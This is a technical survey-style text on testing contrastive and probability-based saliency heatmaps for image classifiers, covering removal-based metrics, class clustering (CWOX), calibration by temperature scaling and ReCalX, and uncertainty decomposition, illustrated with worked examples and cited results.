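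A deletion score depends only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. A's logit map and probability map both rank the invented bird's patches as head, body, tail, so they get identical scores, although the body is half as bright as the head in one map and almost dark in the other. B's logit map ties the body and tail, while its probability map puts the tail first. Removing the tail cuts B's probability from 0.359 to 0.171, but removing the body cuts it only to 0.348. Ordinary deletion can therefore favour a contrastive map even though the test tracks only one class.

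According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. The paper prefers deletion because the first few deletion steps stay close to the real photograph, while insertion starts from a black picture. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) makes the same argument. In one of its comparisons, a random map scored 0.233 on insertion, while occlusion, a long-established method that covers one part of the picture at a time, scored 0.154.

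RISE makes a heatmap for a class by dimming random parts of a picture many times. Each pixel's value is the average probability of that class over the runs in which the pixel stayed visible. For a photograph of several sheep, the maps for "sheep" and "cow" showed that the network recognised the white sheep and took the black one for a cow.

### Sharing probability between two classes

When A's probability falls, deletion doesn't record which class gained. Wang and Wang therefore measured each class's share of the probability held by the top two:

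$$\bar{p}_1 = \frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

This share depends only on the gap between the two logits. For the invented bird, A's share starts at 0.622. It falls to 0.269 without the head, rises to 0.818 without the tail, and stays at 0.622 without the body, because the body supports both species equally.

Their test keeps only the regions where a class's map is positive and blurs the rest, which should raise that class's share. It then does the same for the negative regions, which should lower the share. They used five collections of fine-grained photographs and included only pictures whose runner-up had a probability above 0.1. The table gives the runner-up's average share on the VGG16 network, first for the ordinary Grad-CAM map and then for its contrastive version.

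| Pictures | Before | Positive regions kept | Negative regions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 / 0.776 | 0.418 / 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 / 0.826 | 0.352 / 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 / 0.888 | 0.317 / 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 / 0.805 | 0.369 / 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 / 0.830 | 0.405 / 0.102 |

On the bird images, blurring the ordinary map's positive regions raised the runner-up's share by almost the same amount as blurring its negative regions, so the map failed to separate the evidence for the second species from the evidence against it. Both rises probably occurred in part because blurring any of the bird removes information that distinguishes the two species, which moves the share towards one half.

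For one photograph, the network gave a probability of 0.731 to Northern Fulmar and 0.221 to Black-footed Albatross. Blurring the negative regions of the albatross's ordinary map should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell below 0.05. Blurring the negative regions of the albatross's contrastive map raised the probability to 0.835.

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the bird experiment and blurred equal areas for both maps, so the size of the regions can't explain the gap. The runner-up's share rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the ordinary map's positive regions and to 0.759 with the contrastive map's. They also tested the pictures that the original experiment left out, where the runner-up's share was below 0.1. The winner's share started at 0.985, and keeping the positive regions gave 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. With the negative regions, the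 shares still differed somewhat, at 0.442 against 0.351. The contrastive map was no longer better at locating supporting evidence, as one would expect when the runner-up's share is so small.

A test based on probabilities favours the contrastive map, but the result wasn't guaranteed. Gradients are exact only for very small changes, and blurring half a bird is a large one, so the experiment shows that the contrastive formula remains useful for much larger changes.

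### Grouping the classes before contrasting them

For one photograph, a ResNet-50 classifier gave these probabilities: cello 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081, banjo 0.036, violin 0.021 and electric guitar 0.008. The right of the picture supports cello and violin, and the left supports the other three. A weighted contrast of the cello with the other four would give the violin only 14 per cent of the weight, and most of the rest would go to the acoustic guitar. The resulting map would mainly show where the cello is, and would reveal little about how the network distinguished a cello from a violin.

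Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, deal with this by grouping the classes first. Their method, contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX), has one preparatory step and four steps for each picture:

1. Run the classifier on a large set of pictures, usually its training pictures, and list the top classes for each. Classes that often appear on the same list form a *confusion cluster*.
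2. For a new picture, take the top five classes, or fewer if fewer hold more than 95 per cent of the probability.
3. Divide these classes into their confusion clusters.
4. Make a map for each cluster, subtract the map for all the other clusters together, and set negative values to zero.
5. Inside each cluster, subtract from each class's map the map for the rest of the cluster. Set negative values to zero again, and keep only the places that step 4 highlighted for that cluster.

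The first step borrows a technique for finding words that tend to occur in the same documents, with each list of classes as a short document. Steps 4 and 5 need a single output for several classes at once. The cluster's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, and its logit is

$$z_C = \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c}$$

The gradient of this logit is the average of the members' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. If the maps come from logits and nothing clips the negative values early, step 5 is the weighted contrast from the mathematical analysis, restricted to one cluster. For the cello, this restriction raises the violin's weight from 14 to 100 per cent. The CWOX map for the cello highlights the bottom of the instrument's body, and the map for the violin highlights the middle of the strings.

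The clusters reflect the classifier's general behavior rather than the picture being explained. Screwdrivers and syringes share a cluster because the network often confuses them, though a dictionary of related words would not group them. Computer mice and keyboards also share one because they appear together on desks. If a photograph causes an unusual confusion between classes from different clusters, CWOX contrasts the clusters but never those two classes directly. Xie and his co-authors first considered grouping classes whose heatmaps overlap, which would have depended on the picture, but they couldn't find a threshold that suited every case.

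### How CWOX scored

To test a contrast between a class $c$ and the rest of its cluster, $C'$, Xie and colleagues delete the brightest pixels and track

$$s = p_c\,(1-p_{C'})$$

The score should fall quickly, because $p_c$ should go down and $p_{C'}$ should go up. For the invented bird, with A and B in one cluster, the score starts at 0.379. Removing the head lowers it to 0.086, while removing the body lowers it only to 0.374.

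The two measures are the area under the score's curve, where lower is better, and the total drop in the score, where higher is better. Both count only pixels at least half as bright as the brightest one, and the drop is penalized when those pixels cover more than 5 per cent of the picture. The table shows the averages for ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Map | Area, Grad-CAM | Area, RISE | Drop, Grad-CAM | Drop, RISE |
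|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each class separately | 0.00754 | 0.00518 | 0.0684 | 0.0819 |
| All top classes, subtraction | 0.00719 | 0.00465 | 0.0701 | 0.0835 |
| All top classes, product | 0.00768 | 0.00496 | 0.0522 | 0.0701 |
| CWOX | 0.00578 | 0.00408 | 0.0821 | 0.0897 |

CWOX came first in every column, and on GoogleNet too. However, the test favours it because every comparison is between classes that CWOX itself put in one cluster. The maps in the second and third rows contrast each class with all the other top classes, but they are scored only on contrasts within a cluster. When an image has only one cluster, CWOX is the same method as the subtraction in the second row. CWOX also takes its second-stage Grad-CAM maps from an earlier, finer layer of the network, which may account for part of the gain.

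The product in the third row is *SCOUT*'s formula without the confidence map. It did worse than subtraction on every measure, and its drop was smaller than that of ordinary, uncontrasted maps. (One sentence in the paper reverses the order, but the tables and the rest of the text agree.) This counts against multiplying by a complement to contrast two classes, but the comparison didn't test whether the confidence map would have helped.

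The choice of heatmap method mattered about as much as the contrast. Ordinary RISE maps had a drop of 0.0819, almost the same as the 0.0821 for CWOX with Grad-CAM, and the two were also close on GoogleNet (0.0768 against 0.0764). RISE takes a lot of computation, though. The supplement to the CWOX paper lists 5,000 masks for the first stage and 3,000 for the second.

These averages contain little information about improbable runners-up. The score for cello against violin starts at 0.821, so it can fall a lot, but the score for violin against cello starts at 0.021 × 0.161, or 0.003, so even a perfect map of the violin's evidence can add at most 0.003 to the average. Wang and Wang's share doesn't have this problem, because it compares the two classes only with each other.

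The score can also fall for the wrong reason. If covering the whole instrument left the cello with a probability of 0.02 and the violin with 0.01, the score would drop to about 0.02, although this wouldn't show what distinguishes the cello from the violin. The penalty for large regions discourages such maps but doesn't rule them out, especially when the instrument is small.

### Confidence as an ingredient

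CWOX and the weighted contrast both use the classifier's probabilities to decide which competing classes matter. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the output more directly, by measuring how much of a class's score remains when only part of the image is visible.

Score-CAM takes each channel of the last convolutional layer, enlarges it to the size of the photograph and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. It multiplies the photograph by this mask and runs the network on the result. The class's score on the masked photograph, minus its score on a blank one, determines the channel's weight. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero as in Grad-CAM. The method needs one run of the network per channel, but it avoids gradients, which can mislead. In one example from the paper, Grad-CAM gave the largest of three weights to the channel for an animal's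 head, but showing only the head raised the class's score less than showing either of the other two regions.

Competing classes affect the score only if it is a softmax probability. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, the Score-CAM map for "cat" covered both animals when the weights came from logits, but only the cat when they came from probabilities. The algorithm printed in the Score-CAM paper may not reproduce the cat-only map, because it starts from logits and applies softmax across channels, which doesn't bring in other classes.

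On 2,000 ImageNet pictures, Score-CAM had a deletion score of 0.077 against 0.089 for Grad-CAM, and an insertion score of 0.386 against 0.357. Score-CAM was likely to have some advantage because both the method and the test mask the picture and read off the class's score. The same applies to RISE.

### Confidence as a yardstick

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) introduced two measures that keep the highlighted region instead of removing it. The tester multiplies the picture by the heatmap and compares the class's confidence on the full picture, $Y_i$, with its confidence on the masked one, $O_i$:

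$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50 per cent. The other measure, *increase in confidence*, is the percentage of pictures for which the masked version gets higher confidence than the original. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ had an average drop of 36.8 per cent, compared with 46.6 per cent for Grad-CAM. It increased confidence on 17.1 per cent of pictures, compared with 13.4 per cent for Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM++ again had the smaller average drop, but Grad-CAM increased confidence on more pictures (21.4 per cent against 19.0).

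Confidence can rise when the mask hides a competitor's evidence. A's logit map, rescaled and used as a mask on the invented bird, keeps the head and half of the body. A's probability rises from 0.592 to 0.753 because the mask hides the tail, which is B's best evidence. With a mask that keeps only the head, A's probability is 0.736. Both maps have a drop of zero and count as an increase, so neither measure can show which map better explains the choice of A over B.

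Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, used a map they call Fake-CAM to expose a worse problem. The map is 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, where it is 0, and it is the same for every picture and class. They tested it on all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set. The figures below are percentages for VGG16.

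| Map | Average drop (low is good) | Increase (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

Fake-CAM has an almost perfect average drop because the masked picture is almost identical to the original. Confidence increases for 45.51 per cent of pictures, which is close to half, as one would expect if blacking out a corner pixel raises confidence about as often as it lowers it. According to the paper's text, Fake-CAM is ahead on both measures for all six networks tested, but in the paper's table Score-CAM is slightly ahead on increases for two of them.

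The deletion test detected the fake method, Fake-CAM, on every network. The insertion test detected it on five, but on VGG16 it ranked Fake-CAM above Grad-CAM, even though nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels have the same score and the test adds them in an arbitrary order.

Poppi and colleagues propose combining average drop with how much of the picture the map covers and how much the map changes when the method explains the masked picture. They take a harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any one of its parts is, and Fake-CAM's score falls to 0.01 per cent because its map covers everything. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) adds an "average drop in deletion", for which higher is better. If this measure removes whatever the map highlights, it wouldn't expose Fake-CAM on its own, because removing nearly the whole picture would destroy the classifier's confidence.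 According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), all four older measures were still in common use.

### A hole in the picture is also evidence

Networks learn from whole photographs, so a picture with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data. The probability may change because of the hole itself rather than the loss of what was there. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch of pixels inserted on a plain canvas, which a classifier may confidently call a balloon.

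Comparing two classes removes some of this effect, because a hole that raises or lowers both logits equally doesn't change the gap between them. But a hole can also favor one class. Filling in a Laysan Albatross's white throat with black pixels removes evidence for that species and adds evidence for the black-throated Sooty Albatross. Probability would move from Laysan to Sooty, and the tester couldn't tell how much of the change was due to the added black.

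The easiest way to check whether the filling affects the result is to vary it. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred picture because it has no sharp edges to mislead the network, but they use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Wang and Wang repeated their test with blurring, zeros and the average colour. With the contrastive map's positive regions, the runner-up's share on the aircraft pictures ranged from 0.763 to 0.826, and the contrastive map did better than the ordinary one with every filling. That is reassuring, although all three fillings produce unnatural pictures.

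Inpainting fills the hole with plausible content. Zintgraf and her co-authors did this, using 20 runs of the network for each position of their window. Modern generative models can fill much larger holes, but they work from what is still visible. If the remaining body and tail suggest species A, the model may fill in A's head, and the test will wrongly indicate that the head made no difference. *Counterfactual-Based Saliency Map* (2023) applies a similar constraint to the explanation itself, looking for small changes that alter the answer while keeping the picture close to the real data.

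In a retraining test, the tester also removes the highlighted regions from the training pictures and trains a new network on the altered pictures, so that holes are no longer unfamiliar. This requires a full training run for each combination of heatmap method and amount removed. The result also describes the new network rather than the original, and the new one may have learned to rely on the tail where the original relied on the head. With contrastive maps, the new network can identify the species from the position of the hole if the maps for A always highlight the head and those for B always highlight the tail.

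Another option is to combine pieces of real photographs, which avoids having to fill in removed regions. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) use their explanation of a class to select six crops from a set of photographs, none of which the network assigns to that class, and combine them into one picture. A ResNet-50 network assigned the combined picture to the intended class for 710 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. However, a collage of six crops is still unlike a natural photograph, and this result is for explanations of single classes, although the method can also contrast two.

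The contrastive results in this section all come from convolutional networks. Eriksson and colleagues ran their removal tests only on VGG16, not on the Vision Transformer. A transformer receives the picture as a list of patches, so a tester could leave some out without choosing something to fill the gaps. The picture would still be incomplete, and the network may never have been trained on incomplete pictures.

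### When removal and annotation disagree

Removal tests come closer to measuring faithfulness, while part annotations measure plausibility, so their results can disagree. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a map that highlights the road scores well on deletion but badly on any test that compares the map with an outline of the car. Petsiuk and colleagues designed their tests with this case in mind.

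Redundant evidence causes a different kind of disagreement. Suppose the head and the wing are each enough to identify a species. Covering only the head barely changes the predicted probability, because the classifier can still use the wing, so deletion makes the head look unimportant. An expert or an annotation test would count both parts as correct.

The two kinds of test differ most on deliberative explanations, whose regions are supposed to support both classes. The invented bird's body is the correct region for A and B, and an answer key based on shared parts would list it. A contrastive removal test would score it zero, because A's share stays at 0.622 when the body is removed. Removing a patch of empty sky would also leave the share unchanged, so an unchanged share isn't enough to confirm a shared region. A suitable test would also check that removing the region lowers both logits by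 about the same amount. Removing the body lowers each logit by 1, while removing the sky lowers neither.

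## Whether better-calibrated confidence gives better heatmaps

A probability map subtracts the evidence for each competing class in proportion to its probability, and removal-based methods measure how far a probability falls when part of the image is removed. Wrong probabilities should therefore make both kinds of map worse. Correcting the probabilities takes little computation, but it changes some maps a lot and others not at all.

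### Measuring and correcting the error

The usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n is the total number of predictions. Suppose a classifier labels 100 bird photographs. On 60 of them its confidence averages 0.9 and it is right 48 times, an accuracy of 0.8. On the other 40 its confidence averages 0.6 and it is right 26 times, an accuracy of 0.65. If each group is a bin, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. If all 100 predictions were in one bin, the overconfidence and underconfidence would partly cancel and the ECE would be 0.04.

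A low ECE doesn't make a confidence score useful. A classifier that is right 74 per cent of the time and gives every picture a confidence of 0.74 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which pictures it is more likely to get wrong.

*Temperature scaling* divides every logit by one number, $T$, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the classes, and one below 1 concentrates it. The tester picks the value that gives the correct classes the highest likelihood on pictures held back from training, without changing the network. Guo and colleagues found this method hard to beat. For a ResNet-50 trained on 200 bird species, it cut the ECE from 9.19 to 1.85 per cent. Fitting a full matrix of weights to the logits instead raised the ECE to 21.13 per cent, because so many weights overfit a small set of held-back pictures.

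### What a temperature can change

At temperature 2, the logits of the A/B/C photograph halve to 1.5, 1.25 and 0.25. The probabilities go from 0.592, 0.359 and 0.049 to 0.484, 0.377 and 0.139. The classes stay in the same order. Every entry in a logit map halves too, so the map looks identical after rescaling.

For a probability map, the formula from the mathematical analysis becomes

$$\nabla p_a = \frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{T}\Big(\nabla z_a - \sum_{c\neq a}\alpha_c\nabla z_c\Big), \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_{k\neq a}e^{z_k/T}}$$

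The factor in front is the same everywhere in the picture, so rescaling the map removes it. If only two classes have any appreciable probability, the one competitor has a weight of 1 at every temperature, so changing the temperature can't change the rescaled map.

With three or more classes, the weights change. B's share of the contrast against A falls from 0.88 to 0.73, and C's rises from 0.12 to 0.27. The table shows the expression in brackets for each patch.

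| Patch | $T$ near 0 | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T$ very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.63 | 1.75 |
| Body | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Tail | −1 | −0.88 | −0.73 | −0.5 |

The outer columns show the max contrast and the mean contrast, so recalibrating a classifier moves its probability map along a line between them.

The bird's patches keep their order, but other patches might not. In another photograph with the same logits, one patch might favour A over B by 1 and a second might favour A over C by 3, with each neutral towards the remaining class. Their values are 0.88 and 0.36 at temperature 1, but 0.73 and 0.81 at temperature 2, so the second patch becomes the brighter one.

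Temperature can also change which classes and pictures get an explanation. Species C's probability exceeds a cut-off of 0.1 at temperature 2 but not at temperature 1. Temperature can also change how pictures rank by confidence. For example, the classifier is more confident about a picture with probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) than about one with (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). At temperature 0.5, which might suit an underconfident model, their largest probabilities become 0.70 and 0.75, so the second picture ranks higher.

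No temperature gives the softmax confidence map the separate source of information that the easiness score gets from a second network.

### Calibrate to Interpret

Methods that cover parts of a picture depend on temperature even when only two classes compete. Suppose A leads B by 8 logits on the whole picture and by 4 with one patch covered. A's probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982, although its lead has halved. At temperature 4, the probability falls from 0.881 to 0.731. An overconfident classifier can therefore make an important patch look unimportant.

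Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, found a pattern that fits this. They used VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet classifiers on CIFAR-100, on photographs of food and on CUB, with initial calibration errors between 0.07 and 0.20. They corrected each classifier with temperature scaling and, separately, with Dirichlet calibration, which feeds the logarithms of all the probabilities through a fitted matrix. Then they compared heatmaps before and after on 2,500 pictures from each collection, checking

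- how similar the two maps looked;
- how fast the predicted class's probability fell as they blurred the brightest pixels, and how often a map beat a random one on this test;
- how smooth the highlighted area was.

They also measured how much the heatmaps changed when they added faint noise to a picture, but the test was slow, so they ran it on only 150 pictures from CIFAR-100.

The gains were large for *Meaningful Perturbation*, which searches for a small mask that lowers the class's probability as far as possible, and clear for RISE. Integrated Gradients and plain gradients changed little. Grad-CAM also changed little in early trials, which Scafarto and his co-authors left out of the paper. The derivation predicts little change for a Grad-CAM map made from logits.

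The deletion results need some care, because each map was scored on the classifier it explained. In the two-class example, covering the patch leaves 98 per cent of A's original probability at temperature 1 and 83 per cent at temperature 4, so the deletion score improves even if the map hasn't changed. Scafarto and colleagues found that random maps gave similar curves before and after calibration, which suggests the effect was small in their data. Scoring both maps on the same output would have shown whether the maps themselves had improved.

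Smoothness and stability don't have this problem, and Meaningful Perturbation improved on both. But there may be a duller reason for that. The method minimises

$$\lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + \beta\,\text{TV}(m) + p_a(x\odot m)$$

where $m$ is the mask, the first term penalises its size and the second its roughness. Changing the temperature changes how strongly $p_a$ pulls against the two penalties. Scafarto and colleagues hadn't tuned the optimisation settings, and they note that the method produces artefacts without careful tuning. Some of the gain might be available by adjusting $\lambda$ and $\beta$ instead.

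Temperature scaling leaves the network's weights fixed, so the improvement in the heatmaps can't come from better features. Dirichlet calibration, however, mixes the classes' scores and can change the predicted class, so the new heatmap may explain a different prediction.

*Calibrate to Interpret* leaves retraining to future work. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) lists two popular ways to improve calibration during training, label smoothing, which softens the target probabilities, and mixup, which trains on blends of pictures. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), training with focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight, produced the best-calibrated classifiers in nearly every comparison. But retraining also changes which features the network uses, so a better map from a retrained network doesn't prove that calibration improved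 it. For example, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that training on deliberately altered pictures makes gradient maps sparser but sometimes less stable.

### Calibration on damaged pictures

Removal-based methods run the network on pictures with pieces missing, so its probabilities need to be right on those pictures. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, tested whether a temperature fitted to intact photographs also calibrates the network on pictures with pieces missing. Their measure compares the predicted probabilities of all the classes with the actual frequencies, so unlike ECE it covers the runners-up. The table gives the highest calibration error on ImageNet across different amounts of removal, with missing pixels set to zero.

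| Classifier | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

SigLIP is a vision-language model that classifies a picture by matching it to text descriptions. These errors are not on the same scale as those Hekler et al. measured on intact pictures.

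Using a single temperature improved the heatmaps for three of the four classifiers but worsened them for the Vision Transformer. The same happened when Decker and colleagues blurred the pixels instead. This may be because the transformer was underconfident on intact pictures, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence on damaged ones too, where it was already overconfident.

*ReCalX*, their own method, fits a separate temperature for each tenth of the range from nothing removed to everything removed. It needs only 200 labelled pictures and never changes which class comes first. An odd side effect is that removing empty sky can change the probabilities even if the sky contributes nothing to any logit. If the removal raised the temperature used for the invented bird from 1 to 2, A's probability would fall from 0.592 to 0.484.

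Lower calibration error is not yet a better heatmap. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average squared difference between a map and the one a perfectly calibrated model would give is at most

$$2\,\text{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$$

At 95 per cent certainty, the theorem's second term is 4.9 however good the calibration. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference can't exceed 4, and the theorem, though true, doesn't rule out any possible difference between them.

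In experiments on 200 ImageNet pictures, ReCalX made maps more stable under tiny changes to the input for all four classifiers, three explanation methods and both fillings. With LIME on the Vision Transformer, average sensitivity fell from 1.50 to 1.16. A stable map can still be wrong. The retraining tests come closer to checking whether the explanation found the features that matter, but they used only tables of numbers, not pictures. On an electricity dataset, deleting the three features ranked highest after ReCalX raised the retrained model's loss by 33 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the original ranking.

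An earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), found that ReCalX maps agreed better with the places people had marked as important. This is evidence that the maps are more plausible, but it is less clear that they are more faithful to the classifier. Calibration brings a probability closer to the truth about the bird, but a user who wants to know why the deployed classifier reported 0.99 needs an explanation of that number, even if 0.8 would have been better calibrated. Neither *Calibrate to Interpret* nor Decker and colleagues tested maps that contrast named classes, so nobody in this line of work has checked whether changing B's weight from 0.88 to 0.73 improves a contrastive map.

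### Unfamiliar pictures and confident errors

Calibration describes a classifier's average behavior on pictures like those used to measure it, so a classifier with an excellent ECE can still give high confidence to a picture of something new. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, asked why this doesn't happen more often. They argue that a deep network responds mainly to the features that separate its training classes. An unfamiliar picture has few of these features, so the network's final activations tend to be weak, which shrinks the logits and acts like a higher temperature.

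Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five picture collections in turn, using the other four as unfamiliar pictures. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one; guessing gives 50 per cent. Softmax entropy averaged 88.4 per cent. They attribute 4.2 points of the 11.6-point shortfall from a perfect score to unfamiliar pictures that land in high-confidence regions of the softmax, together with ambiguous familiar pictures. They attribute the other 7.4 to overlap, where an unfamiliar picture produces much the same final activations as a familiar one. A network pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on other tasks reached 99.5 per cent, but the unfamiliar pictures always came from unrelated collections. Pearce and colleagues make no claim about calibration.

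Overlap is the worse problem for an explanation. If an unfamiliar picture has the same final activations as a familiar one, the two also have the same logits, and no choice of temperature can separate them. They will have the same runner-up classes too, all of which may be wrong for the unfamiliar picture.

When a classifier is confidently wrong about a familiar kind of picture, the true class is one of the classes it knows, but may have too little probability to be noticed. CWOX stops adding classes once they hold more than 95 per cent of the probability, so a wrong answer with 96 per cent would leave it with one class and nothing to contrast it with. A tool that explains only the most difficult pictures would skip this one. The weighted contrast would still work, because its weights depend on how the other classes share the remaining probability. But if the true class ranks third or fourth,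 most of the contrast will be with other wrong classes.

### Plotting the top two probabilities for retinal scans

*CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili, 2026) is a current example of how researchers report runners-up. Its small network sorts cross-sectional scans of the retina into four classes: abnormal new blood vessels (CNV), swelling from diabetes (DME), deposits called drusen, and normal. The network classified 95.03 per cent of 10,933 test scans correctly, but scans from the same patient could be in both the training and test sets, which may have inflated that figure.

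One of their figures plots each scan's largest probability against its second largest. Near the diagonal, the two classes are almost tied. Near the line where the two probabilities add up to one, the other classes have almost no probability, so the probability map for one of the top two classes would be high where the other's is low. Many scans had a largest probability between 0.4 and 0.7 and a second largest between 0.2 and 0.45. Another figure plots the largest probability against the true class's probability. It includes errors where the model's confidence was 0.5 to 0.8 and the true class got less than about 0.3. Accuracy alone would not show either pattern.

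The plots can't show whether those confidences are too high, and Sherifi and colleagues say they did no calibration analysis. Their use of label smoothing also makes the confidences hard to interpret. They set it to 0.05, which in its usual form makes the target for the correct class 0.9625. The network misclassified one CNV scan as DME with a probability of 0.938, which is close to the highest confidence it was trained to give.

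Rare classes also got more weight in training, which tends to inflate their probabilities. The network predicted drusen for 1,137 scans when only 887 showed it, and DME for 1,273 when 1,161 showed it. It predicted the two more common classes too rarely. If the weighting is the cause, a single temperature won't fix the problem, because each class would need a different correction. Logit maps would be unaffected, but a probability map would subtract too much of the rare classes' evidence.

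The plots also don't show where in the scan the evidence for the second class lies. To locate evidence, Sherifi and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to eight scans, all of them CNV because the test files were in class order and the sample came from the first few batches. They judged by eye that the maps for the four errors were more scattered than those for the four correct answers. Each map explains only the predicted class, so for the scan at 0.938, a reader can see which areas counted towards DME but not which counted towards CNV.

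## Tracing low confidence to parts of the input

Some methods start with a single measure of the classifier's uncertainty and look for the parts of the image that raise it. Unlike contrastive and deliberative explanations, which start with two or more named classes, these methods often don't name a competing class.

### What raises the entropy

The simplest such method takes the gradient of the entropy $H$, here without the division by $\log K$. Its derivative with respect to a class's logit is

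$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c} = -\,p_c\,(\log p_c + H)$$

For the A/B/C photograph, $H$ is 0.825 and its derivatives are −0.178 for A, 0.071 for B and 0.107 for C. Multiplying these by each patch's contributions to the logits gives about −0.32 for the head, −0.05 for the body and +0.07 for the tail. The tail, which is the best evidence for the runner-up, is the only patch that increases the uncertainty.

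A deliberative explanation for A and B would mark the body instead, because the two species look alike there. Both explanations are legitimate, but someone double-checking the label should look at the tail. Without the tail, the entropy falls to 0.680 and A's probability rises to 0.766.

An entropy map doesn't always mark evidence for the runner-up, though. The derivative is positive only for classes with a probability below $e^{-H}$, which is 0.438 here. If the probabilities were 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the cut-off would be 0.425, and more evidence for the runner-up would lower the entropy because it would take probability from the third class. The map would then mark only evidence for the third class as a source of doubt.

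The gradient can also be far off for large changes. By the gradient's estimate, deleting the head would raise the entropy by 0.32, but it actually rises by 0.08, because B then leads with a probability of 0.63.

### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Low confidence has at least two causes, and it may not be possible to tell them apart from the probabilities. Suppose someone trains ten networks on the same pictures from different random starting points. For one new photograph, all ten networks give A and B a probability of 0.5 each. For another, five networks give A 0.99 and the other five give B 0.99. The average is 0.5 for each class in both cases, so the list of runners-up is the same.

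The first photograph is ambiguous, since every network finds that it fits both species. The networks disagree about the second because the training pictures didn't settle how to classify it, which is typical of unfamiliar input. Researchers call the first kind of doubt *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise or overlap in the data, and the second *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A common way to separate them for $S$ networks is

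$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H(p^{s})}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H(p^{s})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $p^s$ holds the probabilities from network $s$ and $\bar p$ their average. The total is 0.693 for both photographs. All of it is aleatoric for the first, while for the second 0.056 is aleatoric and 0.637 epistemic.

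A single softmax can't distinguish strong evidence for several classes from a lack of evidence for any. Logits of 0, 0 and 0 give each class a third of the probability, and so do logits of 5, 5 and 5, although the first set could mean no evidence for any class and the second plenty for all of them. Softmax also divides all the probability among the known classes, so some class always comes second. That class is a real alternative when the bird is ambiguous, but if the bird's species isn't on the list, the top two classes are both wrong, and a contrastive map would still show which parts favour each.

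Disagreement between networks is an imperfect sign of unfamiliarity. If a new species closely resembles a known one, all ten networks may give it the same wrong label with high confidence.

### CLUE

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, argue that users need an explanation of the prediction when the classifier is confident and an explanation of the uncertainty when it isn't. An uncertain prediction may depend on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, and its heatmap would then depend on them too. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some support for this. As more noise was added to pictures of leaves, epistemic uncertainty rose at every step and the heatmaps became steadily less stable. But the noise may have caused both changes, so this doesn't prove that an uncertain prediction on a clean picture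 has an unreliable heatmap.

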